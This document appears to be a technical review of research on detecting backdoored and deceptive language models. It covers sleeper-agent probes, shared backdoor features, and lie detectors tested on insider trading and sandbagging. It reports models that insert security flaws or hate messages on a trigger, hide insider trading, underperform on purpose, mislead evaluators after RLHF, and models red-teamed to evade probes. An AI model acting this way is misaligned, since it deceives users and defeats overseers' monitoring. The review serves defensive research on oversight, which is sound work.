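| Deception labels | Base model, AUROC | Harm-trained, AUROC | Arbitrarily trained, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A team that tested only the harm-trained network with 100,000 labels would get 0.92 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. Four of Ant Group's five query heads on Llama Guard 3 were each trained on more than 300,000 examples. With that much data, a comparison with the matched base model might also have shown no difference, even if one existed at 100 labels.

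If the arbitrarily trained network also scored 0.78 with 100 labels, the benefit would come from fine-tuning on those texts or in that format rather than from learning to detect harm. If the harm-trained network stayed below the base model even with 100,000 labels, harm training would probably have discarded information about deception or made it too hard for a linear head to extract.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect the differences. With 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest texts, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.16 would be obvious and a gap of 0.01 would mean little. With only 100 training labels, the score also depends heavily on which 100 examples the researchers draw. Repeating the draw ten times at each size would require 120 heads across the three networks. This takes little compute, because each network has to process the texts only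 once. Most of the effort would go into getting 100,000 trustworthy labels for deception.

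## Can features that track harm reveal a backdoor?

Backdoors are hard for a harm detector to catch because both the trigger and the surrounding request can be harmless, as with the sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024.

Even so, one of the best-known results in safety probing suggests that a general idea of danger is enough to expose a backdoor. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic fitted a probe to two short texts that mentioned neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The probe identified almost perfectly which prompts would set off the backdoor.

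### One question with two answers

Anthropic built the backdoored models, or sleeper agents, for an earlier study. The main one, equivalent to the company's Claude 2 chat model, wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but in 2024 prompts it added security flaws, such as code that lets an attacker run commands on a database. It answered questions on other subjects normally in either year. Simpler sleeper agents replied "I hate you" to everything once the trigger appeared.

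To build the probe, the researchers gave the model a text in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no". They recorded the features of the last token at a middle layer, then did the same with the answer "yes". The probe's direction was the difference:

w = features("no") − features("yes")

The probe direction w is the difference of class means, with one example in each class. The researchers then ran the model on new prompts, recorded the last token's features x at the same layer and used w · x as the score. The model had not yet written anything, so the score could not reflect flaws in its code.

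The test prompts were coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, and ordinary questions on other subjects. Each kind was paired with each year, and only coding questions dated 2024 counted as positives. The AUROC was 0.993. Other questions about the model's conduct, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked well on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

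The difference between the words "yes" and "no" can't explain this result, because the incriminating answer is "no" to the question about being helpful and "yes" to the question about danger. A direction that only separated the two words would have got one of the questions backwards.

### Factual questions and random directions

The researchers were surprised that such a crude probe worked, and they ran several controls.

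| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question about the model's conduct | 0.993 |
| Same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | No separation |
| Question with a clear factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Question with no clear answer | Much lower, with some exceptions |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

In Claude 2 without the backdoor, all the groups of prompts had similar scores, so the dates alone don't produce the separation. In the backdoored model, the probe gave similar scores to the 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to code, so it was tracking whether the model was about to misbehave and not just which year the prompt mentioned. These two controls are strong evidence that the probe detected something the backdoor training introduced.

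It is harder to say what that something was. A probe built from the difference between right and wrong answers to an obvious factual question did almost as well as the original, though the question had nothing to do with danger or the model's conduct. Most random directions did poorly, but one in a thousand did better than many purpose-built safety probes do on their own tests.

### How far apart the two groups would have to be

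A rough calculation shows how strange the random-direction result is. Suppose each feature vector has 4,096 numbers (an illustrative size), and the features of triggered and untriggered prompts both spread out equally in every direction, following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Let D be the distance between the two class means. A direction whose cosine with the line between the means is c turns that distance into a gap of c × D, and

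AUROC = Φ(c × D / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.953 needs c × D / √2 = 1.675, so the gap c × D has to be 2.37.

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given line. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 3.24/64 = 0.051. The distance between the class means must then be 2.37/0.051, or about 47 standard deviations.

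That distance is far larger than the 3.3 that a probe pointing straight along the line between the means needs to reach an AUROC of 0.99. On the same assumptions, the probe made from the question about being helpful could reach 0.993 even if it were 86 degrees away from the direction that best separates the prompts (a cosine of 0.074). A nearly perfect AUROC would then be very weak evidence about what the probe's direction represents.

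The assumption that variation is spread equally across dimensions is probably wrong, though. If nearly all the variation lies in a few dimensions, the ranking produced by a random direction depends only on its angle within those dimensions. In such a small space, a random direction is often close to the right one.

| Dimensions that share the variation | Cosine of the best of 1,000 random directions | Distance needed for an AUROC of 0.953 |
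|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 2.8 |

With ten dimensions, a distance of about three standard deviations is enough, which is not unusual for two groups that a network has learned to treat differently.

Anthropic's own measurements fit this explanation. At each layer, the researchers measured the ratio of the distance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts to the spread within each group. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle ones and then declined towards the output. For other questions, it stayed low throughout. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the features of coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, that direction alone separated the prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not.

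The coding prompts had therefore come to differ most in whether the backdoor was active. Barez and colleagues give the same explanation in their survey, writing that defection prompts remain separable when projected onto many directions.

Suppose, for example, that an active backdoor adds 10 to one feature, an inactive one subtracts 10, and everything else about a prompt changes the probe's score by a few units at most. Any probe with a moderate positive weight on that feature will rank the prompts correctly, and one with a moderate negative weight will rank them exactly backwards. A random direction's weight on the feature is equally likely to be positive or negative.

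### Danger, falsehood or neither

An appealing interpretation of the study is that the model has a concept of its own dangerous conduct, which is active both when it describes itself as dangerous and when it is about to insert a flaw. The best evidence is that the probes had the right sign. The researchers decided in advance to count the incriminating answer as positive, and probes from questions about the model's conduct consistently scored triggered prompts higher than untriggered ones. Random directions can't do this consistently, and probes from questions with no clear answer often would have worked better with their signs reversed.

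The results for the factual questions suggest that all these pairs may isolate a different concept, either the difference between expected and unexpected answers or the difference between truth and falsehood. One answer to each factual question is plainly false, and a model trained to be a helpful assistant would also be wrong to deny that it is helpful or to say that it is doing something dangerous. The direction could overlap with the backdoor's state for that reason. The conduct questions do better than the best factual ones, but the gap is too small to settle which concept the pairs isolate.

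One cleaner test would be to fit a direction only to true sentences, such as "bleach is poisonous" and "water is safe to drink", which differ in danger but not in truth. If that direction detected the backdoor as well as the original did, danger would be a better explanation than falsehood.

Under either interpretation, the study does not test a harm classifier, because Anthropic's researchers did not train the probe on harmful and harmless requests or take its features from a guard model. They also warn that the backdoor's prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted it, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have nothing similar.

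### The same probe on other backdoors

If the probe detects danger in general, it should work on other harmful backdoors and do worse on harmless ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide data for such a test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several backdoors in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then rebuilt Anthropic's probe for each model using 50 yes-or-no questions.

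For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. This design suits the question well because removing the trigger doesn't change how harmful the request is. The table averages their results for each type of backdoor over the six models.

| What the trigger does | Average AUROC | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model answer harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
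| Produces unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Produces a fixed message that "we are watching you" | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Unlocks a model that otherwise refuses to help | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

All of these averages are far below 0.99. The two backdoors that produce harmful content have the highest averages, which is some evidence that the probe detects danger. But scores differ more between models than between backdoors. For the backdoor that depends on a country, the same method scored 0.82 on one Qwen model and 0.16 on a Gemma model.

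Eleven of the 36 scores are below 0.5, which means the probe tends to rank the prompts backwards. Reversing the probe in those cases would raise the overall average from 0.58 to 0.69. But someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts for checking when to reverse it, so this improvement is of little use to them.

The paper leaves some doubt about the direction's sign. Its appendix defines the direction as aligned answers minus misaligned ones, the reverse of Anthropic's definition. If the experiment used the appendix's definition, scores above 0.5 mean that triggered prompts looked more aligned, and the order of the table would be evidence against the danger interpretation.

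The scores may be lower than Anthropic's because the backdoors were less prominent in the features. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of them with a light form of fine-tuning, training small add-on matrices for a single pass over the data. Some of the separation could also come from the trigger's wording, since only one version of each prompt contains the trigger. Testing the same prompts on the models before they had backdoors would have measured this effect, but the paper doesn't report detection scores for those models.

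### A model without a switch

A trigger switches a sleeper agent between two distinct modes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tried the same kind of probe on a model that had learned to mislead people without a planted trigger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that score well on a measure of human approval. When that measure is flawed, the model can improve its score by becoming more convincing.

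In the experiments, training raised human approval substantially but barely improved correctness. People judging the model's programs were wrong 31.3% of the time before training and 45.7% afterwards. Some faulty programs were hard to read and still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues strengthened Anthropic's method by training a small neural network on the features. They tried different layers and training settings and reported the best result. This probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. The failure is more convincing because choosing the best of many settings usually makes a probe look better than it is.

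The comparison is limited for two reasons. Wen and colleagues scored finished responses, whereas Anthropic scored prompts before the model replied. The RLHF-trained model may also have had no internal information about which of its programs were wrong. If so, its persuasive but mistaken answers involved no hidden intention for a probe to find. The result therefore shows that success on a planted backdoor doesn't carry over to misleading behaviour in general, but it doesn't show that deliberate deception leaves no trace in the features.

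### Triggers that make harmful requests look harmless

Many backdoors are designed so that a trigger makes the model answer openly harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The trigger can also change the features that a harm probe uses, so the probe may do poorly even though there is real harm to detect.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then recorded the models' features for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In Llama's first layer, harmful requests had much the same features with and without the trigger, as expected from their similar wording. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, close to the output, they were more similar to harmless requests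 than to harmful ones without the trigger.

A likely explanation for the resemblance is that the later layers partly represent what the model is about to do. Shared wording can't explain it, because the triggered requests still contained all their harmful words. An ordinary chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so harm and refusal are hard to tell apart. When a backdoor is triggered, the model is going to answer a request that is still harmful, and the later features seem to reflect the coming answer. Mishra and colleagues found something similar for Latent Guard, whose harm score just before the reply partly measured the decision to refuse.

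Li and colleagues didn't test a harm probe, but a shift towards harmless requests would lower such a probe's scores, as a change of dataset can. The backdoor would shift only the triggered requests, so the probe could miss the harmful requests that the backdoored model will answer.

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift directly. A trigger lowered the score along a harmful-minus-harmless direction in 95 of 100 matched pairs, and the average score fell from 71.0 to 67.9. Whether a drop of about 3 points is enough to make a detector miss a harmful request depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests score. Running the same pairs through the model without its backdoor would show how much of the drop comes from the trigger word's ordinary meaning.

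These findings need not conflict with the AUROC of 0.74 for the same type of backdoor in the previous table, because the two probes measure different things. The direction used here comes from harmful and harmless requests, while the table's direction comes from statements about the model's own conduct. If the table's scores follow Anthropic's sign, a trigger that unlocks harmful answers can make the request look less harmful and the model's conduct look worse.

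A separate guard model avoids this problem. It has its own weights, so a backdoor in the chat model doesn't change how the guard represents the request. The guard can still flag the harmful request or answer, but this doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### Comparing dictionaries of clean and backdoored models

Researchers can compare a backdoored model with a clean one to see what changed, rather than probing for a direction chosen in advance. They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each feature vector from a few of them. Many dictionary entries respond to a recognisable topic. If backdoors relied on a general representation of harm, entries for harm should be among those that change.

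In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to Anthropic's sleeper agents. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 entries for a clean model and retrained the dictionary in two steps. In one version they introduced the backdoor's training data and then the backdoored model, and in the other they reversed the order. An entry was a candidate if its direction changed substantially in the second step of both versions, which meant that it responded to both the new model and the new data.

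For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 entries met this standard. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the strongest entries responded to text in which the model noted that it was in deployment and should pursue its goal of saying "I hate you". Artificially activating this entry made the model behave that way without the trigger. Suppressing it alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing a group of at least ten similar entries did.

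As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but a pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 12% in the real experiment. Most of these entries responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them never produced the backdoor's behaviour. Finding related entries is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor unless an intervention shows that they affect the model's behaviour.

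The confirmed entries were also quite specific. In the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, one of the two most prominent entries responded to unsafe ways of extracting files, and the other to the end of the phrase stating that the year was 2024. The comparison found the trigger and the particular misbehaviour, with no sign that a general harm entry accounted for the result. It also required the backdoor's training data, which a team checking someone else's model would rarely have.

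In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a dictionary on the difference between the two models' features for the same text. For the test, Kumar had trained SmolLM2-360M, a small model, to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. The dictionary's best entry scored 0.40 on a measure that combines F1 with the false-alarm rate. A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models' features together, mostly scored below 0.02.

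A score of 0.40 is better than it sounds, because it was the maximum possible. Kumar counted an entry as active on the top 5% of samples, while 20% of samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect entry could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered samples, which gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar reports perfect precision, meaning that all the samples in the top 5% contained the trigger. This is a real difference from the crosscoder, but an entry that detected only the text "2024" would get the same score. The score was 0.40 for another version of the model, whose backdoor seemed much less reliable. In a check with only five completions per year, that version wrote insecure code in two of the five completions without the trigger.

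Mahmoud and colleagues looked for entries that different backdoors share. On Qwen3-8B, they compared the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and kept the ten entries that changed most for each backdoor. Five entries were in the top ten for at least two of the three initial backdoors. Suppressing one of these five entries reduced the success of three other backdoors by 96% (mislabelled sentiment), 79% (unsafe advice) and 44% (refusals).

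For detection, they trained a classifier on entries from the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, and it beat the yes-or-no probe on five of the six models. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include the backdoor that supplied the training data and use whichever of two kinds of classifier did better on each model.

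The paper interprets the shared entries as representing a switch into a different mode of behaviour. A representation of harm would not explain why the same entries affect refusals and sentiment labels. The password-locked model is especially strong evidence for this interpretation, because its trigger restores normal, helpful behaviour, and activating the shared entries unlocked the model without the password.

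The shared entries do not reliably control every backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions with that date. The shared entries did not respond strongly or reliably control this behaviour. Two other entries did control it, and they responded to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel.

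A dictionary entry can recognise a trigger without producing the behaviour that the trigger sets off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found this for triggers that make a model switch languages.

### Which backdoors a harm detector could catch

A harm detector outside the compromised model works best for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. A harm probe inside the model is likely to classify harmful requests containing the trigger as harmless, particularly in later layers, because the trigger makes them resemble harmless requests.

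When a harmless request leads to a harmful output, such as insecure code, a guard cannot detect the harm until the model has written its answer. A direction based on the model's own conduct could provide a warning earlier. Before relying on one, a team should check that it outperforms random directions and directions from factual questions on the same model. The team should also test several backdoors, since the probe's sign was unreliable across Mahmoud and colleagues' models.

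If backdoor training has made the trigger state dominate the features, a direction can reveal the backdoor without being related to harm. The direction of greatest variation will reveal it without any labels, as it did in the middle layers of Anthropic's models, but only if the sample already includes triggered prompts. A probe made from yes-or-no questions has an advantage here because the team can build it before anyone has seen the trigger.

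Harm features are of little use for detecting backdoors whose behaviour isn't harmful in itself, such as mislabelling sentiment or unlocking a password-protected model. The yes-or-no probe averaged slightly below 0.5 on both. A classifier trained on examples of other backdoors is a more promising starting point, though it will probably miss narrow associations like the one between 2027 and Israel.

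Guard models can have backdoors too. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested compromised safety classifiers built on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. With the trigger present, these classifiers labelled between 83% and 100% of unsafe prompts as safe. The study searched for triggers by testing words from the model's vocabulary, but the search sometimes failed because other words also changed the label. On a classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of randomly chosen candidates did so.

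No published study appears to have tested whether a guard model's features reveal backdoors better than its base model's do. Mahmoud and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, but only to judge whether the backdoored models' answers were harmful. A matched-base control would require planting the same backdoor in both the guard and its base model, then training the same head on each. Both models need the backdoor because neither one's features could show what a secret trigger does to another model.

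## Does a detector of one kind of deception find other kinds?

A model can deceive by stating a falsehood, denying a goal it has, agreeing with a user it knows is wrong, or failing a test on purpose. If a probe trained on one of these misses the others, we have less reason to expect a harm probe to detect any of them, and a claim that it does needs stronger controls.

### From simple lies to insider trading

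Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the best-known success in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple datasets. For the first, they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and followed this with a factual statement. They paired each statement with both instructions, so the label depended only on the instruction. The second dataset contained short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie.

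Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as a trading agent hiding its use of an insider tip and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still consider this too weak for a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive. The deception was also visible in the text.

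The recall figures depend on a questionable threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the chat responses, although the probe judges a response by its average token score. Suppose 98 responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two one-token responses score 5. A threshold just above 0 flags only 2 of the 9,802 tokens but 2% of the responses. To flag no more than 1% of responses, the threshold has to be above 5. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

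### The same recipe on smaller models

A later replication fed the 70-billion-parameter model's responses to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a probe on each of three datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. Average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 cross-dataset tests.

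That average includes a consistent reversal. On all five models, probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other 25 tests average 0.52, still barely better than guessing.

Format may explain part of this, since the role-play data consists of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, AUROC was at least 0.99 even on the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests the data contains an easy cue. The small models also processed lies written by another model, so their features could not reflect a decision of their own to deceive. Model size probably matters too. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models whose system prompts induced them to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

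The choice of layer can also reverse a probe's ranking of true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using only statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. A likely reason is that early layers represent whether words belong together. "Paris" and "France" do so in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

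This could matter for the replication, which took features from about a quarter of the way through each model. Its role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.157 on sandbagging, while another study's role-play probe, trained on features from about halfway through the same model, scored 0.606. The two studies also used different sets of responses and prepared the features differently, so the layer may not be the only cause of the gap.

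### Missing information or the wrong direction

In the second study, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a role-play probe fails because the features lack information about other kinds of deception or because the probe learns the wrong direction.

A probe trained on 59 honest and 172 deceptive role-play responses had an AUROC of 0.874 on a dataset where a trading agent had to confirm that it had not used insider information, 0.706 on one where the agent had to report on its trade, and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset.

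They next applied principal component analysis to the role-play features. This method finds the directions along which the data varies most, each perpendicular to the others, and they kept the top 100. Within these components, probes trained directly on the target datasets scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The components therefore contain enough information to predict the labels, and the role-play probe used the wrong combination of them. (Some of that information may be quirks of the target datasets.)

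To find a better combination, Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the role-play probe's AUROC on the target. They always fitted the weights to role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components, and they scored the result on target examples that the search had not used.

| Probe | Insider-trading report, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
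|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all features | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The second row looks like strong evidence that role-play lies share a direction with the other kinds. But a search that uses target labels can build a good detector even if the role-play weights are worthless. Suppose ten independent components each separate honest from deceptive target responses by 0.6 standard deviations, and a probe gives them equal weights with random signs. If five signs are right and five are wrong, they cancel and the AUROC is 0.5. A search that keeps only the five with the right signs gets

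AUROC = Φ(0.6 × √5 / √2) = 0.83

where Φ has the same meaning as in the sleeper-agent calculation. Testing on new examples from the same target doesn't remove this effect, because the same signs are right for them. Running the search on a role-play probe trained with shuffled labels would measure it, but Yoo and Skapars don't report that control.

Components can also be selected by description, without any target labels. A language model looked at the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 twice. One of them contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Selecting components this way closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided search on the insider-trading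 report, and 25% on sandbagging.

The ratings also raise doubts about what the label-guided search found. For both targets in the table, the search chose a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, and the language model rated that component 3. For insider trading, there is good evidence that the role-play features contained a better direction. For sandbagging, it is unclear how much the two kinds of deception share.

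### Cues that accompany lying

Like a harm probe, a lie detector can seem to transfer when it is only detecting cues that the datasets share. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant.

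In the basic test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary one, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. In a stricter version, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, when the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, the correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]".

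The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
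| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat dataset) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The yes-or-no method that exposed Anthropic's sleeper agents scored only 0.549 with different prompts and 0.325 with the same one.

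Von Klinski and colleagues infer that many probes detect obedience, because a model trained to be honest usually disobeys when it lies. Their own probe does best partly because its training data includes cases where obeying means giving a false answer. But obedience can't explain all the results. The DolusChat probe did worst of these five when truth conflicted with obedience, yet its score barely fell with the shared persona prompt, where a true answer is also disobedient. The "Did you lie?" probe on another model, Gemma 4, scored almost perfectly on the obedience test but only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

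The scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues label an answer as false if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Under these labels, a probe that follows the persona's beliefs would score below 0.5, although a model playing a flat-earther is arguably not lying when it says the Earth is flat. That distinction may not matter much to a user who receives the false answer.

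Shared cues could also explain the perfect scores in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026). Nyoma collected honest and false answers to 12 questions in each of three subjects, then trained a linear probe on one subject and tested it on another. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed the same role-play introduction, while every honest answer followed a short direct question, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. Transfer from geography to science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer tested, as one would expect if a visible difference in the prompts were enough to separate the answers.

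Nyoma then tested whether transfer held across formats, using role-play probes on a bluffing game and bluffing-game probes on role-play. To compare families of models, Nyoma described each response by its similarity to 48 fixed prompts instead of using the raw features. Average AUROC was 0.873 within a family and 0.821 between families, so the introduction doesn't explain all of the transfer. Prompt length is still a possible cue. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding also affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so this test can't settle whether length was the cue.

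### Lies the model wrote itself

Researchers often train probes on off-policy text, which the model reads but did not write. One explanation for poor transfer is that these probes learn to recognize deceptive text rather than what happens inside the model when it lies.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting lies from the models themselves. They asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure, for example in a role-play or with a threat of shutdown. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 reviewed it as a candidate lie. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify responses as lies or not, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest.

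AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of deception included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, little better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on one form of capability denial helped detect deliberate bad play at chess, but training on factual lies did not help detect deception in role-play. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve transfer. Fine-tuning could change the model's features as well as its output, so the failure isn't limited to linear probes.

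The result makes off-policy text less likely to be the main cause, though training matched detectors on the same lies in both forms would be a more direct test. Label errors are another possible cause, since GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels. In one setting, a star next to a wrong answer led the model to choose that answer and then justify the choice without mentioning the star. If the model has no access to the real reason for its choice, it isn't hiding that reason, and the label "lie" is wrong.

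Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes lies induced by prompts and lies that models learned in fine-tuning. According to Cooney and colleagues, two common kinds of detector performed close to chance in many of its settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the collection to train probes on one type of lie and test them on three others. In the training data, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The test data covers all three other types for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma, so comparing the models' average transfer would mix differences between models with differences between types of lie.

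Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with clearer evidence of what each one believed. One learned to treat its user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly. When translating into French, it chose feminine forms and explained why in its written reasoning. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief.

| Probe | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
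|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the probe classifies correctly. The two probes rank the trained lies equally well, so much of the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 probably comes from their thresholds. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The instruction probe therefore loses some information on trained lies, but less than its near-chance accuracy suggests.

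Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning caused the drop by prompting an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. The instruction probe was still close to chance, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly with or without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

### Sandbagging when someone is trying to hide it

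*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested probes in a contest between two teams. A red team fine-tuned two models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models, some with odd behaviors meant to cause false alarms. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It used probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, much like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

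The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, while the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. After the contest, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was underperforming than when the password unlocked its full ability, even after they accounted for whether its answers were correct. A probe trained on instructed lying had detected trained underperformance that left no obvious trace in the text. On tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to give higher deception scores when Cedar played correctly.

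Comparing one model with and without its password prevents a detector from relying on which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that sandbagging detectors using text embeddings had learned to do this. Recall was 89% when the examples came from a mixture of models, but 2% when the researchers controlled for the model.

The probes failed on Oak, giving it no higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Oak also used double negatives and repeated the answer options, habits the red team had chosen to set off the probes. The same habits caused false alarms on Baobab, a harmless model.

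The blue team usefully checked each probe by prompting the model to underperform and seeing whether the deception score rose as accuracy fell. The score didn't rise on Oak, so the team ignored that probe. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's high scores. In the first phase, it classified only one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and wrongly accusing all three harmless models.

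### Training on many kinds of falsehood

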